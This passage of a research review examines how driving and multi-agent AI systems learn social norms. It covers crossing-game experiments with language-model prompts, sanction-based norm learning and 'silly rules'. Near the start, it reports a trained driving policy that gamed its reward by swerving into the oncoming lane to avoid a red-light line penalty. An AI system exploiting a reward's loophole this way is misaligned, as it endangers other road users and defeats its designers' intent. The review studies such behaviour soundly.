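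The car also yielded inconsistently to pedestrians. It stopped for 39% of those waiting at a crosswalk and gave way to those already crossing 85% of the time, usually by passing behind them. Even a rule that was in the reward could fail. The penalty for running a red light applied only to a line across the car's own lane, so the car sometimes swerved into the oncoming lane to get round the line.

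This policy had about a tenth of the parameters of Gigaflow's and only 57 years of practice, so a larger one with more practice might well handle pedestrians better. More parameters and practice are less likely to fix its behaviour at stop lines. If the cars avoid each other equally well whichever one yields, extra practice gives them no reason to prefer the human rule.

### Working out which records a task needs

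A designer can begin with cross-play, which tests agents from separate training runs together. If they coordinate badly, training has left a choice open, and a few records of people making that choice may settle it. If they coordinate well with each other but badly with people, training is probably pushing them all towards the same habit that people don't share, such as rushing, and records can help with that too.

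Developers can write lane directions and red lights directly into the map and the reward, without records of human behaviour. Giving way is harder, because someone has to define it well enough for software to score. Sisask and colleagues say they haven't found a general way to tell whether a car yielded at a stop line, and they suggest learning such behaviour from human data instead.

The records also have to include moments when the convention matters. Hours of driving on empty roads will show which side people use but not who goes first at a junction. If a type of encounter comes up once in ten hours, a random half-hour has about a 5% chance of containing it. Searching existing recordings for those encounters will usually help more than adding another random half-hour.

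Designers can test whether more data would help by training on progressively larger samples. Cornelisse and colleagues found that the penalised agent stopped improving after about 30 minutes of human driving, while imitation was still improving at 52 days. The penalised agent learns most of its driving from practice, whereas an imitator has to learn it from records. The penalised agent did improve when it had more places to practise. With the same 30-minute clone, its at-fault collisions fell from 14% when it trained in 10 scenes to 0.7% when it trained in 50,000. Cornelisse and colleagues say nobody can yet reliably predict how much human data a task will need.

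Some norms may not appear in records of behaviour at all. In Yang and colleagues' crossing game, imitation missed norms that people were following.

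## Extracting social norms from human encounters

An agent that imitates people copies their mistakes as well as their manners. In July 2026, Yang and colleagues tried to separate the two by comparing crossings that went well with crossings that went badly. They argue that the differences reflect social norms, and that an agent can follow those norms once someone has written them as rules and numbers.

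The researchers recorded the crossings in 32 sessions of three people each. In every trial, two of the three played each other, one as a pedestrian and one as a vehicle, while the third played against a simple program. Players never knew whether their opponent was a person or the program. They could only speed up or slow down, using the plus and minus keys. The vehicle had twice as far to go and was twice as fast, so from an even start both would reach the meeting point after ten seconds if neither player pressed a key. The 96 players produced 3,456 crossings between people.

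A pair that crosses without crashing earns between 50 and 150 points under the scoring rule described earlier. Yang and colleagues cut that range into three equal bands and split each band by who went first, which gives six categories, with crashes as a seventh.

| Combined score | Typical crossing |
|---|---|
| High (two categories) | One player held a steady speed while the other accelerated through |
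| Middle (two categories) | Both accelerated, then one braked |
| Low (two categories) | Both accelerated, both braked, and then one went |
| Crash (one category) | Neither gave way |

Players lost about 17 points for each second they spent changing speed, so a pair landed in the top band if the two of them spent less than two seconds in total speeding up or slowing down. "Success" in this study therefore means settling the order early, with little change in speed. It doesn't measure whether either player thought the result was fair.

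### Three principles and their measures

Yang and colleagues found three differences between good and bad crossings. They call the first *outcome predictability*: in a good crossing, it becomes clear early on who will go first. To measure this, they trained a small neural network on the recorded games. It reads the last second of play and forecasts the chance of each outcome: pedestrian first, vehicle first or a crash. The *entropy* of that forecast measures how uncertain it is:

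entropy = −(sum over the three outcomes of p × log₂ p)

Entropy is 0 bits when one outcome is certain and about 1.58 bits when all three are equally likely. If the forecast gives the pedestrian 90%, the vehicle 8% and a crash 2%, the entropy is 0.54 bits. If it gives each side 45% and a crash 10%, the entropy is 1.37 bits.

Entropy fell quickly in the best crossings and stayed high until late in those that ended in a crash. Yang and colleagues also add up entropy over time, and set the boundary between the best and middling crossings at a total of 5.27. A pair that stayed at 1.37 bits would pass that total in just under four seconds, while a pair at 0.54 bits would take almost ten. Because the total can only rise, a pair that passes 5.27 while hesitating stays above it even after the two players sort things out.

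The second principle is *value alignment*, which means that one player should push while the other gives way. The measure borrows the angle from social value orientation, where a low angle is selfish and a high one is generous, but calculates it from how the players move:

reward to self = e^(own average speed so far) × e^(own current speed − typical speed)

reward to other = e^(other player's average speed so far)

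angle = arctan(reward to other / reward to self)

The formula doubles the pedestrian's speeds to put both players on the same scale. Suppose the typical speed on that scale is 3 and both players have averaged 3 so far. If the vehicle is now moving at 4, its ratio is 1/*e*, or 0.37, and its angle is 20°. If the pedestrian has slowed to 2, the ratio is *e*, or 2.72, and the angle is 70°. The two angles add up to 90°, which Yang and colleagues treat as the ideal. The sum would be 40° if both players were moving at 4, and 140° if both were moving at 2.

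In the best crossings, the sum quickly settled near 90°, while in crashes it stayed below that. The sum detects when both players are rushing or both are dawdling, but it doesn't show that either has given way. Two angles add up to 90° exactly when the tangent of one is the reciprocal of the other. Multiplying the two ratios cancels out the average speeds, so the sum is 90° whenever the players' current speeds add up to twice the typical speed. Two players heading for a collision at exactly the typical speed would therefore count as perfectly aligned.

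*Who goes first?* (Kalantari, Yang and colleagues, 2023) linked a driving simulator to a room with a projected street, so that 32 drivers could each meet a pedestrian who was really walking. A questionnaire about dividing money measured how much each person cared about others. The difference between the driver's and pedestrian's scores had no significant effect on who went first. With only 32 pairs, the study could have missed a small effect, but it gives little reason to treat speed at a crossing as a sign of how much someone cares about other people.

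The third principle, *advantage awareness*, is that whoever is better placed should go first. Yang and colleagues varied the starting positions and speeds to give one side an advantage. In one condition, the pedestrian started 14 metres away instead of 15 and the vehicle 32 metres away instead of 30. At their usual starting speeds, the pedestrian would arrive after 9.3 seconds and the vehicle after 10.7. In another condition, both started at their usual distances, but the pedestrian started at 1.8 metres a second instead of 1.5 and the vehicle at 2.4 instead of 3. This advantage looks much bigger, since the pedestrian would arrive after 8.3 seconds and the vehicle after 12.5.

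Yet position was more closely associated with the outcome than speed was (0.25 against 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1). This is probably because a pedestrian can gain 0.3 metres per second of speed by holding a key for a fifth of a second, while a lost metre is harder to recover. Players seem to have judged who could get there first, which can't be determined just by projecting current speeds forward. When neither side had a head start, the vehicle still went first more often, which Yang and colleagues attribute to its smaller crash penalty.

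### From principles to prompts

Yang and colleagues wrote four prompts to see whether a language model could use the principles. Each contained a description of the physics and the scoring, the recent positions and speeds of both sides, and an instruction to give a target speed.

- **Plain:** nothing more.
- **Predict first:** the model must forecast the other player's next second before it chooses.
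- **Cautious:** one added sentence gives the model a personality that fears a collision more than it wants to get across.
- **Norms:** the three principles, with instructions for applying them.

Under the norm prompt, the model should act decisively if total entropy passes 5.27. It should speed up if both sides are hanging back early or midway through the game, and slow down if both are pushing later on. In the first second, it should accelerate if it has the better starting position and speed, and otherwise hold steady. After that, a vehicle may be assertive and keep its priority, while a pedestrian should be conservative and yield.

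The norm prompt also contained information that the other prompts lacked. Each line of the game history included both players' angles and the running entropy total from the network trained on human games. The software also calculated whether the model had an opening advantage and told it the result. Any comparison with the other prompts therefore tests the written norms together with a forecast learned from thousands of human crossings. Adding the same forecast to the cautious prompt would have helped separate their effects, but Yang and colleagues don't report that test.

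### Five models against recorded people

The first test was open-loop. From the recordings, Yang and colleagues picked 6,924 moments when a player had just begun to speed up, had just begun to slow down or was holding a steady speed, with equal numbers of each. A language model then replaced that player for two seconds, setting a new target speed every half second, while the other player's recording played unchanged. They kept the window short to limit how unrealistic the replay became.

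The table compares each model with what people did from the same moments.

| Model | With the plain prompt | With the norm prompt |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | More crash risk, no better at going first | Less crash risk, equally likely to go first |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | More crash risk, no better at going first | Less crash risk, equally likely to go first |
| Llama-4-Maverick | More crash risk, no better at going first | Less crash risk, equally likely to go first |
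| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | More crash risk, more likely to go first | Similar crash risk, more likely to go first |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | Less crash risk, less likely to go first | Less crash risk, slightly less likely to go first |

Asking the models to predict first barely changed how often they accelerated, braked or held steady. The cautious prompt made them safer but less likely than people to go first. With that prompt, Llama braked in 56.5% of the moments. The norm prompt gave the best balance for all five models, so the result is unlikely to depend on a quirk of one model.

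The "crash risk" in this test, however, came from the forecasting network, not from a count of actual crashes. Yang and colleagues flatten the network's output to smooth out sudden jumps. A raw forecast of 98% for one outcome and 1% for each of the other two would become about 61%, 19% and 19%. The figures can be used to rank the prompts, but they aren't crash rates. The same network also supplied the entropy in the norm prompt, so only the models with that prompt could see output from the network used to score them.

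The prompts also seem to contain a mistake, if the supplement prints them as the models received them. According to the prompts, a vehicle loses 22 points when it speeds up by 1 metre a second. Under the game's real rule, speeding up by that much takes a third of a second and loses the vehicle about 5.6 points. A model using the prompt's figure would calculate that a vehicle accelerating from 3 metres a second to its top speed of 6 would lose all 50 of its starting points, when it would actually lose about 17.

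That error could help explain why DeepSeek held its speed in 66.5% of the moments with the plain prompt. All four prompts contain the error, but only the norm prompt also told a well-placed vehicle to accelerate and let it be assertive later. Some of the norm prompt's lead may therefore come from counteracting the error.

### Live games with people

Language models were too slow to play in real time, so Yang and colleagues used *distillation*, which trains a small, fast network to copy the decisions of a larger model. For each prompt, they trained one network on the choices DeepSeek made in the open-loop test. Every half second, the network takes in the positions and speeds from the last second, then chooses whether to accelerate, brake or hold steady and what speed to aim for. It receives neither the entropy nor the angles, so the principles can affect its play only through the decisions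 it was trained to copy.

Another 24 people played 18 games against each of the four networks. Yang and colleagues told them that the pairings worked as in the first experiment, and nobody reported suspecting otherwise. The paper gives most of the results as percentages. Combined with its lists of individual scores, they imply roughly these averages:

| The person's opponent | Opponent's score | Person's score | Total |
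|---|---|---|---|
| Norm network | 51 | 68 | 119 |
| Cautious network | 46 | 60 | 106 |
| Another person (first experiment) | 41.5 | 41.5 | 83 |
| Predict-first network | 47 | 32 | 79 |
| Plain network | 21 | 9 | 30 |

The norm network's total was nearly four times the plain network's and 43% higher than that of two people. Its human partners also did better with it than with any other opponent.

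The norm network scored 89 points more than the plain network, but the cautious network, which came from a prompt with just one extra sentence about fearing collisions, scored 76 more. The cautious network also beat the human pairs by about 28%, so outscoring people in this game evidently doesn't require a model of their norms.

The norm network's remaining lead is 13 points, or 12%. A crash takes 250 points off a pair's score, so replacing a typical good game with a crash lowers the total by about 370. Three or four extra crashes in every hundred games would account for the whole gap. Yang and colleagues report scores for these games but not crash rates, so it isn't clear how much of the lead came from avoiding crashes rather than from smoother crossings.

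The human pairs may also be a weak baseline, because rank-based pay gave people a reason to deny each other points, and the networks had no such incentive.

The norm network's lead might grow among people who meet the same robotaxis every day, because they could learn that the cautious network gives way. The players had little chance to learn this, since they didn't know which network they were facing and met each one only 18 times.

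### Whether imitation could do the same

Yang and colleagues also trained four small networks directly on human decisions. One learned from all the crossings, one from those without a crash, one from the top two bands and one from the top band alone. These four and the four networks copied from DeepSeek then played each other, with 1,000 games for each pairing in each assignment of roles.

None of the imitators matched the norm network. The one trained only on the best crossings did worst of the four, probably because its training data included so few examples of recovering from a bad start.

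The experiment doesn't fully support the paper's conclusion that imitating trajectories can't recover the logic of human coordination. Yang and colleagues derived their principles from the same trajectories, along with the players' scores. Their imitators used plain behavioural cloning, the form of imitation most prone to drift, and there is no particular reason to expect a clone of the average player to play better than average. Cornelisse and Vinitsky's clone also drove badly by itself, but it was useful for guiding an agent that learned through practice. Nobody tried combining cloning with practice in the crossing game.

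### Removing the principles one at a time

Next, Yang and colleagues gave DeepSeek each principle alone and in combination. In the open-loop test, any single principle reduced the estimated crash risk, and all three together reduced it most. The chance of going first stayed about the same. Advantage awareness contributed the least, and adding it to either of the other two principles alone did not reduce the risk further.

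Advantage awareness mattered much more when each network played a copy of itself. Networks without it consistently scored lower, because two identical players in an even position tend to both go or both wait. The norm "the vehicle may be assertive and the pedestrian should yield" breaks the tie.

The opposite rule would also let the two sides tell their roles apart, so the self-play result shows that they need some such rule, but not that this one is right. Games with people could show which rule people expect, but Yang and colleagues removed principles only in the replay test and in self-play, and they didn't try reversing the rule.

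### The principles as rewards

If the principles apply to coordination in general, they should also help an agent that never reads a prompt. Yang and colleagues report in a supplement that they trained two agents by reinforcement learning. Both started from the network that had learned to imitate all the human crossings, and both practised against a mix of opponents whose policies stayed fixed. The first agent received rewards related to its own score and progress. The second received the same rewards but was also penalised when total entropy exceeded 5.27 and when the sum of the two angles deviated from 90°.

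By the end of training, the forecasting network estimated the chance of a crash at about 15% for the agent trained for its own score and 5% for the agent with added rewards. In a tournament of ten networks, the agent with added rewards had the highest individual score and the highest combined score. The agent trained for its own score also scored fairly well, but its partners did worse. This is some of the better evidence for the study's thesis, because that agent had both human recordings and practice to learn from and still hadn't become a good partner.

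The two rewards also differed in other ways. The second agent earned reward for increasing the two players' joint welfare, and it weighted the chance of a crash twice as heavily. Either change could make an agent more considerate without any reference to norms. In Toghi, Valiente and colleagues' merging experiments, rewarding cars for other vehicles' progress was enough to make them leave room. A better comparison would have been an agent with the welfare reward and the heavier crash penalty, but without the entropy and angle terms.

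The printed formula also has no separate term for advantage awareness, although the text says the reward covers all three principles. The calculation does include the unequal crash penalties, but for both agents. The second agent still did very well, so an agent may be able to learn from practice who is better placed, without anyone defining advantage for it.

### Norms or good tactics

Yang and colleagues describe social norms as shared, tacit expectations. A habit of letting the better-placed player go first might fit that definition. But Bicchieri also requires that people who follow a norm believe others think they *ought* to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with brushing one's teeth, which nearly everyone does whether or not they expect others to. A regular pattern of behaviour is therefore not enough to establish a norm.

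The crossing game recorded only behaviour. Yang and colleagues do not report asking players what they owed each other, and players had no way to thank an opponent or complain about one. The three principles could simply be good tactics for a game that penalises speed changes and crashes and rewards going first. A player who cared only about points would have reason to settle the order early, avoid racing a rival who is also accelerating, and give way when badly placed.

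A definition that doesn't depend on beliefs is easier to test, and it suits machines better. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, propose three tests for whether a group has a norm:

1. Members behave more alike than they did before.
2. The pattern depends on how members reward or punish one another, so it should disappear if they lose the means to do so.
3. Groups in similar conditions can settle on different patterns.

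The second test excludes cases in which each individual independently finds the best response to the surroundings, as when every animal in a dry landscape drinks at the only water source. The third excludes cases in which people influence one another but the situation always pushes them to the same result. Anagnou and Salge give the example of trading firms that keep buying faster connections because the fastest firm takes the profit. Each firm's speed affects the others, but competition always pushes them to get faster.

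The crossing game might pass the second test. In another game, language models were rewarded for choosing matching names and penalized for not matching, and Anagnou and Salge accept the shared names the models settled on as a norm. Players at the crossing can also make each other lose points. Anagnou and Salge's requirement is weaker than Bicchieri's, and someone who accepts her account could reasonably say that losing points in a collision isn't disapproval.

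The third test is harder for the vehicle-first habit to pass. If the habit follows from the vehicle's smaller crash penalty, it is a product of the scoring rule, and every group should drift towards it. Swapping the two penalties would be an easy way to check. If pedestrians then began to go first, the habit came from the payoffs, whereas if vehicles still went first, players probably brought the expectation with them from real traffic.

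The existing data could also help, because each of the 32 sessions involved a separate small group whose members met only one another and the program. In games between people, the average score ranged from 13 points in the weakest session to 64 in the strongest. Part of that spread arises because one reckless player lowers other players' scores as well as their own. But some groups may have found a shared rule that others lacked, and comparing who went first in each session would show whether groups found different rules.

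Game theory offers a rival explanation that does not rely on norms. Soni and Fox, whose pedestrians met a real but very slow vehicle, compared people's behaviour with a model called *Sequential Chicken*. The model divides the approach into short steps. At each step, both sides choose to go slow or fast, and each becomes more likely to yield as they get closer. The researchers adjusted only the number of seconds of delay a person would accept to avoid a collision. With the best-fitting value of three seconds, the model closely reproduced how far people got before yielding.

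Three seconds is far too low for a real collision, and Soni and Fox suggest that people were mostly avoiding the discomfort of a near miss, or trusting the safety operator to stop the vehicle. They also say that the model makes the stronger side less likely to yield, so a car would go first more often than a pedestrian. The mixed equilibrium of the simplified crossing game doesn't have this property, but a fairly simple model of self-interest can still produce something that looks a lot like advantage awareness.

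Whether a tactic comes from the game's scoring rule or from a social norm matters a great deal for an agent that moves from the game to a real street. A tactic that depends on the scoring rule may fail when the stakes change, while a norm that people also follow outside the game should still apply. The distinction matters less for an agent that only ever plays this game, since a good tactic earns points whatever its origin.

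Language models complicate the question further because they are trained on so much text about how people behave. *Can LLMs Understand Social Norms in Autonomous Driving Games?* (2024) reports that social norms evolved among language-model agents playing driving games, and that the agents became conservative at an intersection when there was a risk of a crash. Anagnou and Salge use the term *emulated regularity* for a human habit that a model reproduces from its training text when no other agent is enforcing it. An agent that follows the norm prompt is similar, because it does what people did in good crossings but has nothing to gain or lose from their approval.

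### Who should go first

The vehicle-first rule conflicts with the traffic rules at many crossings, including British zebra crossings. Kalantari and colleagues note that many US states also require drivers to yield at intersections and marked crosswalks.

Kalantari and colleagues' experiment shows how much a visible rule can change who goes first. They varied how many seconds away the car was when the pedestrian reached the kerb, and whether there was a zebra crossing. Each extra second multiplied the odds that the pedestrian went first by about six, and a zebra crossing had as much effect as 2.7 extra seconds. At a zebra crossing, pedestrians always went first when the gap was five seconds or more, but without one they went first just over 80% of the time even when the gap was seven seconds.

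People with more time to cross were more likely to go, which supports the idea behind advantage awareness. But an agent that knew only the positions, speeds and crash penalties would misjudge many of these encounters because it wouldn't know about the zebra markings. The researchers had reminded everyone that pedestrians have priority at zebra crossings, so ordinary drivers might respond less strongly to the markings. There were no collisions in 1,279 crossings, although the researchers had told both drivers and pedestrians to imagine they were late for an important meeting.

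Yang and colleagues' framework could probably include legal priority, because the norm "whoever is better placed goes first" doesn't define what counts as an advantage. But a designer who counted legal priority as an advantage would be deciding what the norm ought to be, which goes beyond extracting it from people's behaviour.

### From the keyboard to the kerb

The average crossing in Yang and colleagues' game lasted 6.2 seconds. Both players could see everything that mattered, neither could steer, and the worst outcome was losing points. Real pedestrians can step back, wave or look at the driver, and they don't know what a stranger stands to lose. The threshold of 5.27 is especially unlikely to carry over unchanged, because it depends on how long a crossing takes and on a forecasting network trained only on this game.

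In *Realism drives interpersonal reciprocity but yields to AI-assisted egocentrism*, Shirado et al. (2025) had 120 pairs of people play another game of chicken, steering either physical robot cars by remote control or virtual cars on a screen, with or without automatic steering. Realism and automatic steering both improved performance, but realism did so by encouraging people to reciprocate, while automatic steering did so by making them more self-centred. Rules learned from people pressing keys may therefore miss some of the give and take that appears when the cars are real.

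The choice of models also limits the findings. Yang and colleagues used small, fast models, partly to mimic the time pressure people face, and only DeepSeek's decisions were used in the live games. Larger models, such as those in Chirra and colleagues' study, might need less help at the crossing or make better use of the principles.

Yang and colleagues answer such doubts mainly by pointing out that the principles helped across five language models, persisted through distillation and also worked as rewards. They say the norm prompt aims at high-quality rather than average human play, so they don't regard outscoring people as a sign that it has departed from human norms. They acknowledge that the language models themselves never played people live and that the study doesn't explain where the principles come from. They expect the approach to extend to delivery and service robots, but haven't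 tested it there.

By early December 2026, no other team appears to have published a replication or a detailed critique. The data and code are available on request from the authors, so others could reanalyse the sessions, or correct the vehicle's costs in the prompts and run them again. Testing in a linked simulator would be a sensible step before trying a real road. *Testing the Validity of Multiparticipant Distributed Simulation* compared driver–pedestrian pairs in such a simulator with recorded encounters at similar places in the same British city, and found that people used similar nonverbal communication in both. Pedestrians in the simulator could turn to look at the car, hesitate at the kerb or step back from it, none of which Yang and colleagues' players could do.

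## Learning norms from approval and punishment

Players in the crossing game couldn't show approval or disapproval, but people on a real street do, by waving, glaring, honking and shouting. These reactions show an agent which conduct other people object to, and the agent can't learn this by comparing good crossings with bad ones.

### Predicting what the group will punish

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) built agents that learn a group's norms by watching who punishes whom. The agents move around a simulated world and can "zap" each other with a short-range beam. Whenever one agent has another in range, a record that all agents can read stores what the first agent saw and whether it fired. Firing counts as disapproval and not firing as approval.

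Each agent then learns three things at once:

1. It trains a *classifier*, a network that sorts what it is shown into categories, to predict from the picture whether the group would disapprove.
2. It learns to punish as the group does. Whenever it fires, it earns a bonus if its classifier predicted disapproval and pays a penalty, normally twice as large, if it didn't.
3. It learns to collect food and to avoid doing things that get it zapped.

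The researchers never tell the agents which conduct is wrong. If the early, nearly random zapping happens to form a pattern, the classifiers learn it, the bonus leads agents to punish in line with it, and the pattern gets stronger.

Agents choose not to fire far more often than they fire, so training gives the two groups of examples equal weight. The classifier therefore predicts disapproval for any target that agents fire at more often than average. If agents fire at 3% of all targets but 10% of idle ones, an idle agent scores about 0.78, above the cut-off of 0.5.

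Vinitsky and colleagues tried this in two games. In the first, 16 agents can replant berry patches in red, green or blue. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so the group gets more berries if everyone plants the same one. But half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and the other half get twice as much from green. Each agent also does better by eating while others plant. In the second game, agents eat apples, which grow only if the group concentrates on cleaning up one of two kinds of pollution. In both games, an agent takes on the colour of whatever it last planted or cleaned, and tends to turn grey when it eats, so the others can see who has been working.

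Groups with the classifier agreed on one berry colour more often than groups of ordinary reinforcement-learning agents without it. They also collected more reward overall, even after subtracting the losses from punishment. The number of zaps was about the same in the berry game and higher in the pollution game, so the gain must have come from how agents used them.

Some groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred. If agents happen to plant a lot of blue early on and zap those who plant nothing, the classifiers learn to label planting blue as approved. An agent that then switches to a better colour risks punishment. Vinitsky and colleagues see this as realistic, since human groups get stuck with bad norms too. But it is less desirable in a machine, because an agent that enforces whatever it sees others enforce will help keep a useless norm going.

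The researchers froze the classifiers after 50 million steps because, when the classifiers kept training throughout, reward rose quickly and then fell. One possible reason is that once punishment has eliminated a behaviour, the classifier gets no new examples of it being punished and stops classifying it as wrong. Freezing the classifiers also meant that the agents couldn't adapt if the norm changed later. Agents that learned only from the zaps they saw themselves still did better than agents with no classifier, but by a smaller margin than agents with the shared record.

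### Updating belief in a list of rules

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) made learning much faster by giving agents a list of 68 possible rules in advance. Some are prohibitions, such as not picking apples on someone else's land. Others are obligations with a trigger and a deadline, such as requiring a cleaner who finds the river more than 30% dirty to clean it within 20 steps. Each agent estimates how likely each rule is to be real. It assumes that everyone else knows the real rules and mostly follows them while pursuing their own interests, so it learns most when someone passes up a benefit.

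To update its belief in a rule, the agent works out how likely the other person's action would be if the rule held and if it didn't. Suppose the candidate rule is that on a narrow hill, drivers going down wait for drivers coming up. A driver going down reaches the narrow part first and finds the way clear, but waits anyway. Without the rule, going is worth 2 points more to the driver than waiting. As in inverse reinforcement learning, the probability of each choice is proportional to *e* raised to its value, so the chance of waiting is 1/(1 + *e*²), or about 12%. With the rule, going also costs the driver 4 points for breaking it. Waiting is now worth 2 points more, and its probability is 88%. If the agent started with a 5% belief in the rule, Bayes' rule gives

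0.05 × 0.88 / (0.05 × 0.88 + 0.95 × 0.12) = 0.28

A second driver who waits raises the probability to 74%, and a third raises it to just over 95%, the level at which Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan count a rule as learned. If the next driver goes first, the probability drops back to 74%.

The agent then plans within the rules it has accepted. Most of the time it collects as much reward as it can without doing anything prohibited. When something triggers an obligation, it puts its own goals aside until it has done what the rule requires. On the hill, it would drive normally until it met a car coming up.

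In the main test, a newcomer watched three experienced agents who followed five rules. After 300 steps it had learned roughly four of the five, but it had also accepted about nine others. Some of these differed from real rules only in a threshold, while others were accidental. For example, the cleaner kept the river from getting more than 55% dirty, so newcomers concluded that moving around was forbidden when the river was dirtier than that. In the same way, a car could infer a parking ban on a street where it never sees anyone park because there is nothing to stop for.

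The newcomer made the opposite mistake with a rule that farmers must pay their cleaners. Farmers had to chase the cleaner to hand over the apples and often failed. The newcomer couldn't distinguish a rule that is hard to follow from one that doesn't exist, so its belief in the rule averaged only 40%.

Drivers also stop for reasons that have nothing to do with rules. The one on the hill may have been checking a map. If the agent assumes that 30% of drivers stop for such reasons, it needs to see seven drivers wait, instead of three, before its belief in the rule passes 95%. Seven is still very few, and it is enough only because the right rule was already on the agent's list.

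No agent punished another in these experiments. The agents complied because the researchers had built in a penalty for breaking any rule an agent believed in. The resulting patterns might not count as norms by Anagnou and Salge's tests, since they don't depend on how agents reward or punish each other. Groups that started with only novices still converged on shared rules, but many of those rules were useless.

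Sanctions would fit easily into the method. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan point out that a sanction is both evidence that a rule exists and a reason to follow it. Suppose other drivers honk at 10% of those who break a real rule, and at 2% of those who do the same thing where there is no rule. A honk then makes the odds that the rule exists five times as high. Seeing a driver go first on the hill divides those odds by about 7.4, so a honk at that driver would cancel most of the effect.

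### Rules with no direct use

Both kinds of agent picked up useless rules, but Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* that such rules can be valuable to a group. They call a rule *silly* if following it gives nobody else a direct material benefit, however much it means to those who follow it. Their main example comes from the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men use only dark feathers on their arrows and keep the arrows warm in smoke, though neither practice seems to make the arrows fly better. The others mock the one man who makes very long arrows with bright feathers. On the road, the thank-you wave may be close to a silly rule.

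Silly rules let members of a group see whether people are still enforcing rules. A member wants to know whether bystanders will step in when it matters, but finding out during a serious dispute is risky. It is safer to see whether anyone objects when someone breaks a silly rule, such as a ban on wearing bright feathers.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this with simulated groups of 100. Members meet in pairs, one as the potential victim of a rule-breaker and the other as a bystander. In an important encounter, the victim gains 1 point if the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 if not, so members gain on average from staying in the group only if more than half of it are punishers. In a silly encounter, the victim has nothing at stake. Members can leave at any time.

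In one test, 60% of members were punishers, but the researchers made the members unsure of this. Seeing a single bystander not punish was enough to lower a member's estimate from 60% to 40%. When being a punisher was only a small burden, about three-quarters of the groups in which 90% of encounters involved silly rules survived to the end, with half their members left on average. Groups with fewer silly rules were more likely to collapse, and those that survived lost most of their members. When only 40% of members were punishers, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner, which was the right outcome because members no longer benefited from belonging.

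The benefit disappears when members already know how well the group enforces its rules. A punisher still loses 0.02 points in every encounter to signal willingness to punish. In a group where 90% of encounters are silly, that adds up to 0.2 points for every important one. A victim gains an average of only 0.2 points (0.6 − 0.4) from an important encounter, and members are victims only half the time, so punishers lost more than they gained and these groups collapsed rapidly.

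The argument also assumes that a punisher punishes every violation, which may not hold in traffic. In the model, someone who objects to bright feathers will also step in over a serious wrong. But a driver who glares at people for not waving thanks may do nothing about a dangerous overtake. The more often people who enforce silly rules ignore serious violations, the less their enforcement of silly rules reveals about the important ones.

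Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, found a different benefit, which is practice. Eight agents gather berries worth 4 points each. One kind is poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent eats it, the poison cuts the value of further berries to 1 point. The delay makes it hard for an agent to work out which berry poisoned it. Agents can also punish each other with a beam that takes 20 points from the agent firing it and 35 from the agent it hits.

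The researchers compared three sets of rules. In the first, nothing is taboo. In the second, the poisonous berry is taboo, so the other agents see an agent change colour when it eats one, and whoever punishes it gains a net 15 points. In the third, one harmless berry is taboo as well.

*Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2021), an earlier manuscript of the study, reports that agents never learned to avoid the poison without a taboo. They did learn with one taboo, and learned better with the extra one. Agents with both taboos eventually ate fewer forbidden berries than agents with a single taboo, even though twice as many kinds were forbidden. The extra taboo helped because chasing down an offender takes the same skill whatever the offence, so more offences give agents more practice. Once the group punishes quickly and reliably, agents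 can more easily learn what to avoid.

The gain in total reward was temporary, however. After correcting for the number of tests, the silly rule showed a clear advantage in only the third and fourth of ten training periods. The group loses 20 points each time it enforces a silly rule, and these losses eventually offset the benefit. A 2020 version of the study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, did find one lasting improvement. Some groups with only the useful taboo relapsed into punishing innocent agents, while groups with both taboos did not.

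The researchers supplied the taboos, the colour change and the reward for punishing, so the experiment doesn't explain where silly rules come from. It also gives engineers little reason to add silly rules, since they can have agents practise enforcement by staging more violations of the rules that matter.

The findings are more useful for understanding the people an agent meets. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that silly rules can vary from place to place for no reason, whereas important ones usually change only for a reason. An agent should therefore expect to relearn courtesies in a new city more often than rules about speed. If it can't follow every rule, for example while clearing the way for an ambulance, it should drop the courtesies first. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ask whether large numbers of self-driving cars that ignore silly rules would make it harder for people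 to tell how well a group enforces its rules, but they leave this to future work.

### Newcomers built on language models

Language models learn a lot about manners from text, but some of that text is old. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* warns that robots trained on such text could perpetuate norms that people have recently dropped. A robot can update its norms by observing which ones a group currently enforces.

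Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Modules*, studied a case in which a newcomer has to find out which authority sets the group's rules. A GPT-4 agent joins a farming village where one or more chieftains announce which crop to harvest. The other villagers follow fixed programs that make them obey one chieftain or none, and criticise anyone who does otherwise.

For each possible action, the agent's added module predicts whether the community would criticise it and whether each chieftain would. A standard learning algorithm then gives less weight to chieftains whose views are a poor guide to what the villagers criticise. For example, if each mistake halved a chieftain's weight, three mistakes would reduce it to an eighth of its original value.

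When the villagers followed one of several chieftains, the agent with the module harvested the right crop at least 90% of the time, while an agent without it often failed to settle on that crop. When there was only one chieftain and nobody followed him, the agent with the module learned to ignore his announcements if there were five other villagers. If there was only one other villager to criticise it, it often obeyed the chieftain anyway. Each setting was tested in three trials. The villagers also criticised the agent in words, naming the crop and sometimes the chieftain, whereas drivers who honk seldom explain why.

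Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, used far less informative sanctions. A newcomer discusses hard exam questions with two other language-model agents that follow a hidden rule, such as replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble". If the newcomer breaks the rule, the others reply only "No response." If it follows the rule, they share their reasoning, which helps it answer correctly. The researchers invented the rules so that the newcomer couldn't already know them.

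Remembering the last ten discussions wasn't enough. Newcomers with only a memory mostly failed to follow the rule, even when a frontier model was in charge. They did much better with an extra step in which a language model edited each message to fit the group. Wynn and colleagues tried four versions of this step:

- copying the style of the other agents' messages;
- writing down the rule first and then applying it;
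- comparing messages that follow the rule with those that drew a refusal;
- tracking what each member seems to believe the rule is.

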